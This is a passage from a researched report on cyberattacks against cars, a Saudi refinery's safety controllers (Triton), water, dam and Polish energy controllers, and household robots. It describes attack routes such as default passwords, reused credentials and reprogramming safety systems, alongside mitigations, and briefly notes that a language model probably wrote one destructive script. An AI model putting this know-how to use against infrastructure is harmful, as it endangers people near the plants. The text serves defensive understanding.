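The club alerted Cariad on 26 November 2024. Volkswagen later said that it had corrected the error, that the leak included no passwords or payment data, and that only the club had accessed the records. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* repeated Volkswagen's statement and also reported that the data had been available for months. None of these reports describes a way to send commands to the cars.

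### When a data breach becomes a takeover

Subaru and Volkswagen exposed similar information about where people had driven, but the exposed systems differed in what else an intruder could do with them.

| Company | What the exposed system allowed | Highest level of control reported |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Reading records of cars and owners | Reading data |
| Subaru | Reading records and changing who may use a car | Sending ordinary commands |
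| Kia | Reading records and changing who may use a car | Sending ordinary commands |
| Unnamed carmaker | Sending new software to telematics units | Controlling the engine and gears, according to Kaspersky |

The manufacturer's servers identify a car's owner by an entry in a database. If an intruder can change that entry, the servers will pass the intruder's commands to the car as if they came from the owner. Volkswagen's exposed records only described where cars had been, so altering them would have corrupted the location history but not moved any car.

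An attacker who can only read data may still gain control of cars if the data include credentials. Kaspersky's auditors got from a contractor's notes to the CAN bus because they several times found a password that opened another system. Volkswagen's assurance that no passwords leaked therefore matters for the cars' safety as well as customers' privacy. After any leak, a carmaker has to find out whether the exposed data would let someone log in to the system that commands its cars.

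Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that taking over a car's steering remotely is much harder than headlines suggest, because an attacker would probably have to get through several layers of security. It considers data theft and the disabling of whole fleets more realistic threats. The Subaru and Kia cases fit this view. The researchers did not demonstrate control over steering or brakes, but they could reach large numbers of cars, including millions of Kias, according to SecurityWeek's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*.

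Kaspersky's audit fits less well, if its account is accurate. The carmaker and its contractors had several layers of protection, but credentials stored in one layer gave access to the next.

### What a set of 649 verified flaws can show

Four cases can't show how common such weaknesses are, particularly since researchers publish their most striking findings. Wang and colleagues' sample of 649 vulnerabilities is broader.

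Eight competitions took place in China between January 2023 and April 2024. Each lasted about 15 days and involved six vehicles, for a total of 48 from 19 manufacturers, including BMW, Tesla and Audi. Teams received a car and its app but no technical documents. After finding a flaw, a team had to reproduce the attack on another car of the same model, one it had no legitimate access to. This requirement excluded attacks that worked only for someone who already had the owner's login.

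The competitions produced 751 reports, and researchers submitted another 139 outside them. The organisers removed duplicates and tested the rest on real vehicles. This left the 649, of which 57 came from outside the competitions.

The cloud platform, roughly the back end, had 245 of the flaws, or 37.8%. Entertainment units came next with 32.0%, while telematics units had only 28 flaws. Each car connected to an average of 5.1 cloud platforms, so an attacker had several sets of servers to try.

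Authorisation flaws were the largest group by type, with 236 cases, or 36.4%. Wang and colleagues use the term broadly, counting 75 weak passwords, which are strictly authentication failures, along with 135 cases in which a system gave access to people who should not have had it. They concluded that the industry's main problem was neglect of basic security practices rather than an inability to stop advanced attacks. The Subaru and Kia cases support this conclusion.

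The results are less clear on whether cloud flaws lead to takeovers. Wang and colleagues labelled 38% of all the vulnerabilities as able to give an attacker control of critical functions, but none of the 245 cloud flaws has that label or the one for unauthorised unlocking. Most of the cloud flaws could have leaked data, and many could also have helped an attacker install ransomware, which locks a system until the victim pays.

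Subaru's portal may be less unusual than this makes it look. The totals add up only if every flaw of one type in one location received the same labels, so the classification could easily hide a few cloud flaws that unlocked cars.

Wang and colleagues rated 55% of the flaws as low risk and only nine as critical. Four of those nine were in the cloud platform, more than in any other location. They usually rated a flaw as critical because it affected many vehicles, for example every car of a brand or more than 300,000 vehicles.

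The competition format probably influenced these shares, because teams with 15 days and a cash prize have a reason to look for flaws they can find quickly. Teams could find nearly all the cloud flaws with ordinary website-testing skills, but they often had to extract and study the software on a chip to find flaws in the control computers. An attacker with a year to work might find a different mix.

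Most participants and 58% of the cars were from China, and about 95% of participants had competed before. Confidentiality agreements prevent the organisers from naming the models, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The sample also can't show what fraction of cars are open to attack. If one car has 20 known flaws and another has two, a better team may have tested the first.

### The Gothenburg study of 413 published flaws

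In October 2026 many news outlets covered research from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology on 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software. Srijita Basu and four colleagues had published it in Software Quality Journal on 12 September, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*.

Basu and her colleagues drew the 413 flaws from published records, not from tests on cars. They collected entries from the National Vulnerability Database covering January 2022 to September 2024 and checked them against other security sources, as TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir* explained. They also scanned 20 open-source software projects used in cars or in their development, in a separate test, and found 827 vulnerable libraries (pieces of reusable code).

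External applications, including phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for the largest share of published flaws, at 36.2%. Software built into the car accounted for 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The external share had nearly tripled since an earlier study of flaws from 2010 to 2019. Basu and her colleagues still found an increase when they applied the earlier study's method to the newer records, which reduces the chance that the trend came only from sorting flaws differently.

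The Gothenburg figure of 36.2% is not directly comparable with the 37.8% from Wang and colleagues, who counted phone apps separately from the cloud platform. Adding their apps to the cloud gives about 48%, which is the fairer comparison. Some difference is expected, because competition teams can attack a carmaker's live servers, while a public database mostly lists flaws in products that customers install.

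Curry's account of the Subaru flaw doesn't mention a CVE number. A public entry would have had little practical use, because only Subaru ran the staff portal and customers had nothing to update. If other carmakers' web flaws also go unlisted, the Gothenburg study will have undercounted the kind of weakness that exposed Subaru's fleet.

Published counts of flaws also depend on how much attention a product gets. *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school, scanned car operating systems and found 1,203 documented flaws in Automotive Grade Linux and eight in the smaller Eclipse S-CORE. The gap is due partly to how much software each system includes and partly to how many people examine it. The researchers also tried one attack on three platforms, and it worked on two.

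About 45% of the 413 flaws in the Gothenburg study had a high severity rating, but Basu stressed that not every reported flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to the driving controls. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reported that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Most of the 413 didn't appear in any of the exploitation records the researchers checked. These counts may be low, since an intruder could take over a Subaru or Kia without the owner being notified.

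## Triton, the attack on a plant's safety controllers in 2017

On the evening of 4 August 2017, six safety controllers shut down Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Intruders had put malicious software on the controllers, and a fault in that software triggered the shutdown. Most reports call the software Triton, but some call it Trisis or HatMan. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a reconstruction from public reports, the complex stayed shut for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

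Triton was a malicious attack, unlike the demonstrations on cars, and it targeted the equipment that protects a plant when the ordinary controls fail.

### Why a refinery has a second set of controllers

A refinery's valves and burners can push the process towards an accident if the ordinary controller running them fails or an operator makes a mistake. According to E&E News, Julian Gutmanis, a security contractor who reportedly led the first investigation, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and possible explosions.

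A safety controller is designed to stop the process without waiting for an operator to agree, as a circuit breaker does. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers usually connect to the plant's equipment in a way that prevents the ordinary controllers from continuing the process.

Petro Rabigh used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on the output. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service, and if all three fail, the controller can put the equipment into a safe state. This design protects well against broken parts but not against a bad program, because all three processors would run it and produce the same wrong result.

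Engineers keep safety control separate from process control so that a single failure can't disable both. But many plants connect the two systems to the same network, which saves wiring and lets operators see safety readings on their usual screens. An intruder on that network can attack the safety controllers directly. Dragos captioned its diagram of this arrangement "Typical (Insecure) SIS integration", where SIS stands for safety instrumented system.

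### From the office network to the safety workstation

The intruders entered Petro Rabigh's office network from the internet through a badly configured firewall. Idaho National Laboratory says this happened no later than May 2017. The company later hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) reported that the intruders had spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the workstation used to program the safety controllers. The two accounts are compatible because the laboratory gives only the latest possible date of entry.

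The intruders stole administrators' credentials. Around 29 May they used these and a historian server (a computer that stores a plant's process readings) to get into an engineering workstation in the ordinary control system. From there they could reach the safety equipment. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders relied heavily on the remote access tools that administrators use. The intruders also contacted the controllers outside normal hours, when fewer staff would be there to respond to an alarm.

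Little of this was specific to refineries. Kaspersky's auditors also relied on a misconfigured firewall and other people's passwords.

The intruders were hard to remove once Petro Rabigh had discovered them. The security team changed passwords and began requiring a second login code, sent by text message. But the intruders were still inside the company network and changed the phone numbers listed for some accounts to receive the codes themselves, according to E&E News. Subaru's owner accounts had a similar weakness, because an intruder could edit the records that the check depended on.

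### The key switch

The Triconex model at Petro Rabigh had a physical key switch. Engineers turn it to "program" to load new code and to "run" for normal operation. The controller should refuse changes while the switch is set to "run". ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon*, an advisory from the US government's team for industrial security, states that Triton could install itself only when the switch was set to "program".

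E&E News reported that Petro Rabigh was operating some of its controllers with the switch in that position, and that the intruders could overwrite only those. None of the published accounts explains why staff had left the keys there. Convenience is a plausible reason, since turning the key means going to the controller.

According to CISA's *HatMan* (2019), the protocol for programming the controller also required neither authentication nor encryption, although a plant could restrict which network addresses could connect. That restriction wouldn't have stopped someone who had already taken over the programming workstation, because its address would have been allowed.

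Triton then exploited weaknesses in how the controller handled memory to gain full privileges. Schneider and the US government found two flaws during their investigation, and both received CVE numbers in the 2018 series. ICS-CERT gives one of them a critical base score of 9.0. In December 2017, Dragos had incorrectly written that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products.

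### What Triton could do

Once installed, Triton let an attacker read and change the controller's memory and run new code while the controller continued to operate. It accepted commands from any device on the safety network, whatever the position of the controller's key switch, so turning the key back to "run" wouldn't have locked the intruders out. The changes existed only in memory, and CISA says a full reset would have erased them.

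With this access, an attacker could try to stop a safety controller from reacting to dangerous pressure, or make it shut down a plant that is running normally. Dragos judged the shutdown much easier, because almost any unexplained change in a safety system will make engineers stop the plant and investigate. To cause physical damage, an attacker has to know which protection to remove, how to make the process dangerous at that point, and whether some mechanical device would still prevent the damage. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn all this through a network alone.

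Triton could in principle infect controllers of the same model and software version at other plants, but each plant has its own process and safety program. An attacker would have to redo much of the work at every site to cause damage, whereas the Kia researchers could send the same commands to millions of cars.

The intruders at Petro Rabigh changed the software on safety controllers, which put them in a position to disable the safety functions, the highest level of control. There is no public evidence that they disabled any protection before the plant shut down.

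### Two shutdowns

The first shutdown came on 2 June, two months before the one that exposed the attack. According to Dark Reading's account of a later US indictment, the intruders installed an early version of Triton on a controller connected to sulphur recovery and burner management, and the refinery went into an emergency shutdown within minutes.

Petro Rabigh called in Schneider, whose specialists tested the controller on site and then took it to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual. Staff treated the shutdown as a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after a week, and the intruders kept their access.

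E&E News reported that analysts regard this as a missed opportunity. Idaho National Laboratory lists 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing in the 90 days before the August shutdown. But the lab compiled the list in hindsight, and the intruders had disguised their files as ordinary Microsoft and Schneider software. In June the engineers were also looking for a broken part, which was a plausible cause because controllers do sometimes fail.

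In August, the program code on a controller's redundant processors failed a validation check, and the controllers began a safe shutdown. The control room staff had seen nothing unusual. The technical accounts attribute the shutdown to a fault in the malware and don't mention any dangerous condition in the process. They don't support E&E News's description of the shutdown as a "last-gasp effort" to prevent a gas release and explosion.

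Investigators looked more widely this time. They noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then found the Triton files.

Both times, the safety controllers worked as designed by stopping the plant when something was wrong inside them. But both shutdowns depended on mistakes that the malware's developers could have corrected. ICS-CERT's *HatMan*, an earlier version of the US government's malware report, warned that they might already have done so. CISA describes a test of a modified copy with known bugs fixed, which confirmed that an attacker could run code of their choice on a controller. A corrected version might have stayed on Petro Rabigh's controllers without causing a shutdown that would prompt an investigation.

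### What the intruders wanted

Investigators have direct evidence of what the intruders did to the controllers but have had to infer why. Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast* quotes a report by FireEye, Mandiant's parent company, which had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut down the plant by accident. Help Net Security's *Attackers disrupt plant operations with ICS-tailored malware* gives some of FireEye's reasons. The attackers had targeted a safety system, had persisted for a long time and had no clear way to make money from the attack.

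This is a fairly strong argument that the attackers were interested in physical damage, since a safety controller is of little use to someone stealing documents, but a weaker one that they had decided to cause it. The sources who spoke to E&E News thought the attackers meant to keep their access and wait, and said the attackers' ultimate goal was unknown.

Safety controllers don't run the process, so disabling them does not by itself make a normally running plant dangerous, according to the US government's first report, as quoted by SecurityWeek. To cause damage, the attacker would probably also have had to interfere with the ordinary controls. CISA considered it "very likely" that someone had developed a component for this, but said it had not been discovered.

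Miller and colleagues found that the intruders had access to the ordinary control system but did not tamper with it or use it to learn how the plant worked. This counts against the idea that they were about to cause an explosion, though they could have planned to do that work later or had information about the plant from another source.

The US government made a stronger claim in March 2022, when it unsealed an indictment against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Gladkikh and his co-conspirators designed Triton to stop the refinery's safety systems from working, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby. The department also alleges that they tried and failed to break into a US company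 with similar refineries in 2018.

The indictment's claims are allegations, and it doesn't name the refinery. Hart Energy reported that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia. In 2018, FireEye had linked the attack to the same institute with "high confidence", though it acknowledged having no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton.

### Stuxnet and the operators' screens

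An earlier computer worm, Stuxnet, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment site around 2010. Like Triton, it reached programmable controllers through ordinary computers. CISA considered Triton more advanced than Stuxnet in its ability to directly compromise a safety system.

Operators are also a safeguard because they can stop the process if a reading looks wrong, but they need accurate readings to do this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Triton's designers meant the control system to run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally". ICS-CERT similarly warned that someone exploiting the flaws could "misinform" the safety system as well as control it.

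The operators at Petro Rabigh noticed nothing unusual on 4 August, probably because the process was running normally, and there is no sign that anyone there saw false readings. But many plants send data from the safety controllers to the operators' screens over a shared network, so one intruder could presumably disable a protection and hide the evidence. Operators would then need another way to check the process, such as a gauge mounted on the pipe.

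### Protection that doesn't depend on the network

Triton showed that an intruder can attack a safeguard along with the system it guards if the safeguard is software the intruder can reach. In that case, a hazard calculation that assumes the two fail independently underestimates the risk.

Several analysts reply that plants have other protection. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* argues that mechanical safety systems limit the damage an attacker can do through a controller. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and has no software for an attacker to change. Dragos expected such layers to prevent the worst damage in most cases. CISA warned that people could get hurt, but it also acknowledged that such layers might prevent this.

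This is sensible engineering, but the attack at Petro Rabigh did not test it, because the plant shut down before anyone tried to make the process dangerous. The published accounts don't describe the plant's mechanical protection, and CISA said it could not assess the effect on any individual plant. Mechanical devices also cover only some hazards. A relief valve, for example, can limit pressure but can't turn off a burner.

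The evidence for the key switch is better. Petro Rabigh had some controllers set to "program" and others set to "run", and the same intruders could reprogram only those set to "program". This is close to a natural experiment, although it covers a single plant and relies mostly on anonymous sources and a criminal accusation. Engineers still have to turn the switch to "program" whenever they make a legitimate change, and intruders who had already waited almost a year could have waited for that. Once installed, Triton worked regardless of the switch's position, so the controller's software seems to enforce the "run" setting, at least in part.

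ICS-CERT passed on Schneider's advice to keep the controllers in locked cabinets, never leave them in "program" mode and show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also told plants to remove the key and secure it. These measures cost little, and most of them would have helped at Petro Rabigh.

Schneider also urged customers to move to a newer model of the controller, which is a much bigger job than installing an update on a car. Newer models check a digital certificate before they accept a program. CISA called the certificate check a stopgap at best, because the certificates are on the programming workstation, which the intruders had taken over.

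A stronger option is to put the safety controllers and their workstation behind a firewall that lets readings out but blocks commands from coming in. Dragos notes that an attacker would then also have to find a flaw in the firewall. Some plants instead use a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. With the firewall, engineers have to walk to the safety workstation to change the program, but Dragos says they should need to do this much less often than they update the ordinary controls.

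## Water, dam and power controllers reached over the internet

The intruders at Petro Rabigh spent almost a year in the company's networks and wrote their own software for its safety controllers. Attackers had an easier way into an American waterworks, a Norwegian dam and about 30 Polish wind and solar farms between 2023 and 2025. Each site had a login that anyone on the internet could reach, and the attackers got in largely because passwords were weak or unchanged.

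### Aliquippa and the Unitronics controllers

In November 2023, intruders broke into equipment at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. WaterISAC (2023), which passes security warnings to water utilities, reported the case on 27 November. American and Israeli agencies then confirmed the same kind of break-in in several states since at least 22 November. The intruders used the default password to log in to programmable controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and left an image announcing the hack and denouncing Israel.

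CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* attributes the attacks to a group affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The group seems to have chosen its targets by the product they used, regardless of who owned it. According to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), the attackers probed networks for a connection typical of Unitronics controllers and then ran scripts to confirm what they had found. Such a search could find a small town's waterworks as easily as a big city's.

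A default password can't establish who is connecting, because the same password works on every unit whose owner hasn't changed it. BMW made a similar mistake when it put the same secret keys in every car. The Unitronics weakness therefore affected every controller that was online and still used its default password.

The image shows that the intruders could change what a device displayed. Someone with that access to a controller could probably also have interfered with the equipment it ran, but the image is not evidence that these intruders did. The image also exposed the intrusion immediately. An intruder who wanted to keep access would have left the screen alone, so similar intrusions that didn't change the display could have gone unnoticed.

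CISA told operators to look for default passwords, require a second proof of identity at login and install Unitronics's latest software. It also pointed to its advice for manufacturers on getting rid of default passwords.

### The valves at Bremanger

On 7 April 2025 someone fully opened the valves of a small dam at Lake Risevatnet in Bremanger, western Norway, and the valves stayed open for four hours. heise online's *Cyberattack* reports that, according to the security company Claroty, the dam's control panel was accessible over the internet and protected by a weak password. After logging in, the intruder needed no further exploit because the panel is designed to open the valves.

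The valves regulate the minimum flow, the amount of water the dam has to let through to the river. Opening them released an extra 497 litres per second, or about 7,200 cubic metres over four hours. Officials said the riverbed could take 20,000 litres per second, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), so the extra water was about 2.5% of the river's capacity. Water Power Magazine reported that the water level was also well below flood capacity.

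The size of the valves limited the damage that anyone with the password could do. This was a fortunate feature of the dam, which serves a fishery and isn't part of the power grid, according to The Record. The same password on a large floodgate above a town would have been far more dangerous.

The owner, Breivika Eiendom, noticed the problem the same day and told the authorities on 10 April, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025). Four hours is a long time for a valve to be in the wrong position, though it is short compared with the months at Petro Rabigh.

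Press reports differ on who was to blame. In August 2025 Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's security service PST, linked the attack to pro-Russian hackers. ArcticToday carried a report that called them Russian hackers, and Water Power Magazine wrote that PST had accused Russia itself. PST's later *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) is more careful and attributes the attack to "a pro-Russian hacktivist group". The passage is about influence operations by foreign intelligence services, which hints at state involvement, but it does not claim that Russia ordered the attack.

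PST called the operation unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage, and thought it was meant to attract attention. A video of the incident appeared on Telegram the same day, which fits that view. But the group may also have picked the fishery dam simply because it managed to guess the password.

### Thirty substations in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. The attackers did not try to collect a ransom, and CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson.

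Wind and solar farms feed electricity into the grid through substations that are normally unstaffed. The company that runs the local grid monitors and controls these substations remotely. At every affected farm, a FortiGate device served as the firewall and provided remote access for staff. Its login was open to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication.

CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got past the login, because the attackers later reset the devices, which erased the logs. Some of the devices had previously had known software flaws, in some cases for long periods. Reusing the same accounts and passwords at many sites is also common in the industry. One stolen password could therefore have given the attackers access to many farms, which would help explain how they reached 30 of them.

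Behind the firewall they worked through the equipment in order of network address, at least partly with automated tools.

| Device | Its job at the substation | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal unit, a controller for remote supervision | Passes readings and commands between the substation and the distribution company | Installed corrupted software on one make and deleted the files on another |
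| Protection relay | Detects electrical faults and isolates them | Deleted files it needs to run, in two cases |
| Operator's computer | Displays the state of the substation | Ran a program that destroys files |
| Serial device server | Connects equipment with older types of cable to the network | Reset it, changed its password and gave it an unreachable address |

The attackers used default passwords to get into devices of all four kinds. Some of the operators' computers had administrator passwords other than the default, which the attackers tried and failed to break, and those computers survived. An installer's choice of password determined the outcome here, as the key switch had at Petro Rabigh.

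The corrupted software made the terminal units crash on startup and restart endlessly. Newer versions of the units' software could have checked for the manufacturer's digital signature before accepting an update, but owners had to switch the check on, and none had. The Nissan Leaf's second chip, by contrast, made that check every time. Switching on the Polish units' check might not have protected them, because a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed let attackers bypass it.

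The attackers therefore changed the software on the controllers. At two points they also disabled protection relays, which do for a substation roughly what a safety controller does for a refinery. CERT Polska doesn't describe any electrical fault while the relays were not working.

The attackers had prepared for weeks. On 8 December they changed the settings on an operator's computer so they could control it from elsewhere on the network, and on 25 December they scanned for devices and tried logins. Nothing in CERT Polska's account of the farms suggests that anyone noticed before the equipment failed.

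### Why generation continued

The terminal units carried the distribution company's orders to the substation but didn't generate the electricity, so when they failed, the company lost its readings and remote control while the farms kept producing power. It is fairly safe for a wind farm to keep running without instructions, unless the grid has too much electricity and the company needs the farm to produce less. Someone would then presumably have to drive there to reduce its output.

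CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to put power generation at risk too. It also reported that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid at that time. The grid was therefore protected because the affected substations carried only a small share of the country's power. That protection would weaken if the same passwords gave access to several hundred farms.

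Distribution companies in Poland also typically require the substation to communicate with their control room over a simple serial link. CERT Polska believes this makes it harder to attack the company from a compromised substation. It doesn't mention any such attempt in its account, so this protection may not have been tested in December.

### From a wind farm to a heat plant

The heat plant supplied nearly half a million customers. Its network had shown signs of an intruder between March and July 2025, and again late in the year, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible both times. The intruders stole passwords and took a particular interest in industrial control machines. On 29 December they released a program to destroy the files on the plant's computers. Security software stopped the program after it began altering decoy files, halting the damage on more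 than 100 machines. A modified version also failed that day.

A smaller heat plant, serving about 50,000 residents, fared worse. CERT Polska published the details only in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm that had no dealings with it.

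Both sites had a device on a private mobile network managed by the distribution company. Companies use such networks to keep their equipment off the public internet. But this one let any device contact any other, just as Sprint's network had let a stranger's device contact a Jeep. The attackers got into the wind farm's mobile router through its firewall, then used the router to search the private network. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used the controller to get into the plant's internal systems.

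They had already tried and failed to log in to the plant's own firewall from the inside, but they could reach the industrial controllers without access to it. They spent about a week exploring, including a Sunday and Christmas Day.

Early on 29 December the attackers put several Siemens controllers into stop mode and set passwords that kept staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process shut down. This was another case of attackers controlling a physical process, and it affected plant operations more deeply than anything done at the wind farms.

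Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, by resetting the controllers and reloading backup copies of the control programs. The outage was short and customers kept their heat and electricity because the plant had usable backups and, unlike a remote, unstaffed installation, people on site who knew what to do.

Staff noticed the shutdown immediately, but because maintenance was under way, they took it for a contractor's mistake and reported it for information only. Petro Rabigh's staff had likewise treated their first shutdown as a mechanical fault. CERT Polska knew what had happened elsewhere that day, so it suspected an attack and asked for more information. If the attackers had struck only this plant, the shutdown might still be attributed to the contractor.

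The repairs wiped the controllers' logs, and the attackers damaged the controller they had come through so badly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Investigators could retrace the attackers' route largely because the wind farm's router ran an older version of its software, which kept login records even after a reset.

CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to enter a plant through a private mobile network. It surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that the permissive setting was common in Poland. It recommends blocking connections between devices that don't need to communicate, and trusting a private mobile network no more than the internet when its security can't be verified.

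### The blackout claim and the attribution

A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) also describes a foiled plot to cut power to 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings give this little support. Its figure of nearly half a million refers to customers who get heat from the large plant, where the attackers targeted computers and data. Losing those computers could well have interrupted heating in freezing weather, but the published evidence doesn't show how the attack would have caused a power cut on that scale.

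A turbine had stopped briefly, so the Polish government (2026) understated the effects when it announced in January that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences".

Experts also disagreed about who the attackers were. CERT Polska traced the attack to hijacked servers and routers, in a pattern that largely matched the one used by a group known as Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this group is thought to belong to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, but that the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the file-destroying program and the tools of Sandworm, another group with a history of destructive attacks on Ukraine, but thought it too slight to identify the attackers.

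The script used against the manufacturing company didn't help identify the attackers either. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of it, so it lacked the habits by which investigators recognise a programmer. The script overwrote only parts of each file, apparently for speed, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Center 16 of Russia's FSB for the attack on Poland's power grid, according to SC Media UK's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB*. CERT Polska's follow-up did not attribute the attack on the smaller heat plant. The same attacker was probably responsible for both, since the two attacks shared a route through a wind farm and treated network devices identically.

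### Rockwell controllers in the United States in 2026

Attackers affiliated with Iran moved on to another manufacturer's products. On 7 April 2026 six US agencies warned that these attackers were exploiting internet-facing controllers, including Rockwell Automation's Allen-Bradley models. The warning, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), confirms that the attacks disrupted controllers in several sectors. SecurityWeek listed water, energy and government services, including local municipalities, among the targets. Some organisations also lost money, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026).

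The attackers interfered with project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and manipulated the data on operators' screens. This is more serious than the image left on Unitronics controllers in 2023. The agencies confirm the screen manipulation, which had been only a possibility at Petro Rabigh.

The agencies updated the warning on 22 July, adding guidance to help engineers detect malicious changes in reusable code modules inside Rockwell programs (CISA, 2026). A programmer writes such a module once and uses it wherever the same task comes up, for example to start each of a dozen pumps. One altered module could affect all the pumps, and an engineer who checked only the main program could easily miss the change. The update suggests that investigators had found changes of this kind, or at least thought them likely.

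In its summary, Crowell & Moring advises companies to find their exposed controllers and disconnect them from the internet or harden them without delay. Water utilities received much the same advice after the Aliquippa attack.

### Why the devices stay within reach

Many owners need to reach their controllers remotely, so they cannot simply disconnect them. A substation has no staff to read its instruments, and attackers entered the Polish heat plant through a controller that was there to communicate with the distribution company. Without a remote connection, somebody would have to visit every site for each reading or repair.

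Industrial equipment also stays in service for a long time, and patches often have to wait for a maintenance period. Kommune-CSIRT (2023), a security team shared by Norwegian municipalities, complained in a presentation to the water sector that components often stay in use too long. It described one municipality where staff could log in remotely without two-factor authentication, some passwords were weak or reused, and updates were too rare. One municipality can't show how common these problems are, but two years later attackers used a weak password to open the valves at Bremanger.

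Small operators often rely on contractors to install and maintain their equipment. A contractor with dozens of sites saves time by using the same accounts at all of them. The attackers in Poland evidently expected such reuse, because one of the usernames they tried on the smaller heat plant's firewall belonged to a company that installs remote control systems at renewable energy sites.

Security work can also be missed when responsibility is split between companies. The Polish distribution company had specified how the wind farm's mobile router should carry its data, but nobody had set requirements for the page used to administer the router. The manufacturer of the protection relays had recommended steps that would have disabled their default account, but the installer did not follow them.

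CISA wants manufacturers to fix the password problem before controllers ship. This makes sense because one manufacturer's design decision can replace a step that thousands of waterworks would otherwise have to remember. It would have closed off most of the entry points used in these attacks. However, it does nothing for controllers already installed, which will remain in service for years. It is also not always enough. The wind farm's router forced its installer to choose a new password at the first login, but the attackers still got in. CERT Polska could not determine whether they had obtained the password or exploited a flaw.

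### What internet scans can count

Researchers usually count exposed controllers by contacting internet addresses in bulk and recording which ones respond as a controller would. The attackers who searched for Unitronics devices used much the same method. Such a scan can find a controller or control panel that is directly online.

An internet scan would have missed the controllers in the Polish attacks. Those at the wind and solar farms were behind firewalls, so a scan would have shown only the firewall's login. CERT Polska at first suspected that the controller at the smaller heat plant had been exposed to the internet by accident, but ruled this out after checking which devices of that type had been visible at Polish addresses. The usual method of counting exposed controllers would therefore have left this one out, even though it gave outsiders a way to stop a steam turbine.

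Scans can also make the danger look greater than it is. A device that responds to a scan may be a decoy set up by researchers, or control very little. A scan would have counted the Bremanger panel as one exposed system, the same as the panel of a dam that could flood a valley.

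## Robot mowers, vacuum cleaners and humanoids

The danger from a robot that moves around a garden or a living room depends on who is standing nearby. This makes it harder to judge than the danger at Bremanger, where the valves could release only a limited amount of water no matter who controlled them. The security company IOActive (2026) notes that a flaw in a robot can hurt the person next to it, whereas a flaw in a web application leaks data. In 2017, its researchers assessed more than a dozen robots, found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and exploited industrial robots built to work beside people.

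Many household robots now connect to their manufacturer's servers, as cars do. In 2026, researchers gained control of mowers, vacuum cleaners and a humanoid robot, usually because a credential worked on more machines than it should have.

### One password for every Yarbo

Yarbo sells a yard robot that can mow lawns, blow leaves or clear snow. It weighs over 200 pounds (about 90 kg), navigates with cameras and connects to the internet over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* puts its price at $5,000. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, published flaws that gave him control of every active Yarbo.

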